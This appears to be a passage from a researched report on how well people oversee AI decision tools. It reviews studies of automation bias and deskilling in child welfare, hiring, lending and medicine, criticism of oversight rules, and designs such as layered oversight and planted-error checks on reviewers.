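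Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a time, mistakes in the data on families' histories made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were more likely to order an investigation when the score they saw was too low than when the same score was correct.

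Those decisions seem to have been sound. Among the investigated families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half went on to receive services. After the county introduced the tool, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, although other changes could have contributed. A summary of the research in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* suggests that the workers caught so many errors because they could look up the correct family history in other records and didn't have to rely on the score alone.

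Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks. Working together helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. Adding a human reviewer may therefore reduce accuracy more often now than it did. However, average accuracy does not show whether reviewers prevent the rare, serious errors that are the main reason for having them.

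The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with the kind of professionals who might oversee AI in hiring or lending. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task and decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

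About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the biased system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the biased one. The biased system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair system did not remove bias over nationality.

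The professionals often disagreed with the software, but not in a way that removed its bias. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI.

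The experiment was simpler than real recruitment, where a manager may meet the applicants and has to work with whoever gets the job. But it shows that counting how often people overrule a system is a poor test of oversight.

### Automation bias and lost skill among clinicians

Automation bias was first studied in aviation, and some of the clearest recent evidence comes from medicine. Sánchez's review describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

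People can also rely too much on an AI system when it flags nothing. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Both experiments used far more AI errors than a clinic would normally see, and no patients were at risk. Their findings are still compatible with MASAI's good results, because AI can help on most cases while making people worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose software flags 90 of 100 cancers. With its help, radiologists find 95% of those 90 and 39% of the other 10, or about 89 in total. Without it, they find 80% and 71%, or about 79 in total. Screening improves overall, but the cancers of the ten patients the software misses are less likely to be found.

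Training may not prevent people from being misled by AI errors. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with a language model available. For one group, the model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

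In an earlier experiment, the same incorrect advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Replacing the software with a second doctor would therefore not remove the problem if the first doctor saw the second doctor's answer before deciding.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access made so little difference. GPT-4 is now old, but a more accurate model would not help doctors who could not tell when to accept its advice.

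Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that an overseer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced specialists at four Polish centres who performed colonoscopies, which examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The specialists found such growths in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

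Seasonal variation or a change in patients could explain some of that fall, and Sánchez found no other direct evidence of lost skill. AI does help during the procedure, raising the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomised trial. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unassisted skill for this gain, as long as it has a plan for days when the software is unavailable.

### Green's case against oversight rules

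Green reviewed 41 policy documents on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed human discretion, and others called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. He argued that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

He also argued that such rules can make matters worse. An agency that could not defend a flawed tool on its merits can promise that an official will check the results. If the official misses an error, the agency can blame the official. The people who bought the tool and decided how to use it escape scrutiny, although they had more power to prevent the harm.

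One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replied that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough to justify the change.

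Another example is the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detectives had done poor work, but his department had chosen to use software that he himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green concluded that if an agency does not trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. This is a good rule for a tool whose errors nobody can reliably spot. It is less convincing where people and software have different information, as in Allegheny County, a case Green acknowledged. Abandoning a tool also leaves the decision to people, who may be even less accurate.

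Green's warning about loopholes applies more to the US personnel agency's guidance than to the EU AI Act, because only the US guidance lets careful human review exempt a ranking tool from the stricter rules. That exemption depends on people being able to review the tool carefully, which Green doubted they could do.

### Designing better oversight

An overseer needs the power to step in, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, the ability to concentrate and the motivation to do the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses these four conditions, which come from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Formal authority provides only the power to step in.

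Faas and colleagues held workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answers the AI tended to mark badly. The workshops were small and did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors, but they suggest that deployers should tell overseers which outputs to focus on.

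Asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the system's answer can also help, according to experiments that Green cites. MASAI's hidden marks worked on a similar principle. But the person then has to do most of the work first, so the organisation saves less time.

Organizations can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors in their work, as airport security software does when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. Suppose an insurer plants 50 wrong decisions among the thousands that a team reviews in a month, and the team catches 30. The team's detection rate is about 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 46% to 72%. The insurer can use this estimate to work out when review is worth its cost, which is better than assuming that reviewers are independent and rarely wrong.

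The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a team that spots an absurd payment may still miss a plausible one. The insurer also has to remove every planted error before it affects a customer.

People who see one case at a time cannot detect some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays that found the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who ignored a false alert could not know how often the model was wrong overall.

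This is the strongest argument for layered oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight:** a person corrects or stops individual outputs. A radiologist rejects a wrong finding.
- **Systemic oversight:** someone looks for patterns across many cases and can change the system or the way people use it. A developer notices that accuracy is falling and retrains the model.
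- **Compliance oversight:** someone enforces laws and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses reports from patients to demand changes.

At each layer, overseers need the right information, the ability to notice and interpret it, and a practical way to act on it. They also have to report problems, because a radiologist who corrects the same AI mistake every week without reporting it protects only their own patients.

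Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They tested whether the template was useful for planning, not whether it reduced harm. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the checking to the other. Adding layers of oversight increases this risk, so each layer needs a named person with a specific job.

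Sánchez suggests studying how often people overrule the software, but warns that this rate is an ambiguous measure of oversight. A rate close to zero may mean that reviewers approve everything without looking, or that the software is very accurate. Sánchez also suggests regularly testing clinicians without AI, which could reveal lost skill before the software fails. Neither measure has an established target yet.

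### When there is little to check against

An overseer may have some evidence at the time of a decision but never learn the right answer, or may have no evidence then and learn the answer later.

| Use | What the overseer can check at the time | When the right answer becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms | The image itself | After a biopsy or further screening |
| Identifying a suspect by face | Alibi, phone records, height | Often during the investigation |
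| Screening reports of child neglect | The family's records | Partly, if someone investigates |
| Predicting reoffending | The facts behind the score | Months or years later, and only for people who are free |
| Ranking job applicants | Qualifications and experience | Never for most rejected applicants |

One might expect oversight to work worst for the tasks at the bottom of the table, which include judging people and predicting what they will do. Most uses on the EU's high-risk list involve at least one of these tasks, so oversight would then be weakest where the law most often requires it.

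The experiments only partly support this. Some of the largest failures occurred with mammograms, which have a clear right answer, while the child-welfare workers did well in a field where the right answer is often disputed. Having other information when they made the decision helped the workers. The radiologists had the AI's suggestion and the image, which was sometimes hard to read. No study has compared the same kind of oversight across all these tasks, so nobody can yet rank the tasks with confidence.

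The lack of a right answer harms oversight more over time. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they got no feedback on their own decisions or the AI's. Without feedback, overseers cannot learn when to trust a system, and their employer cannot tell whether their corrections are improvements.

Automation bias is also a legal problem. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that proving it requires some idea of what an unbiased person would have decided. In hiring, that depends on what counts as fair, and the AI Act leaves it unclear whether an employer's overseer must follow the provider's definition. If the overseer and provider measure fairness differently and the overseer changes the shortlist, one will regard the change as a correction and the other as a new bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the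 only workable way to prove automation bias.

Employers can still test the parts of the job that have right answers. They can plant a CV whose experience the software has misread, or swap two applicants' scores, and see whether recruiters notice. They can also have recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the ranking. Comparing these assessments with those made using the ranking would show how much it influences recruiters, but not whether it improves their decisions.
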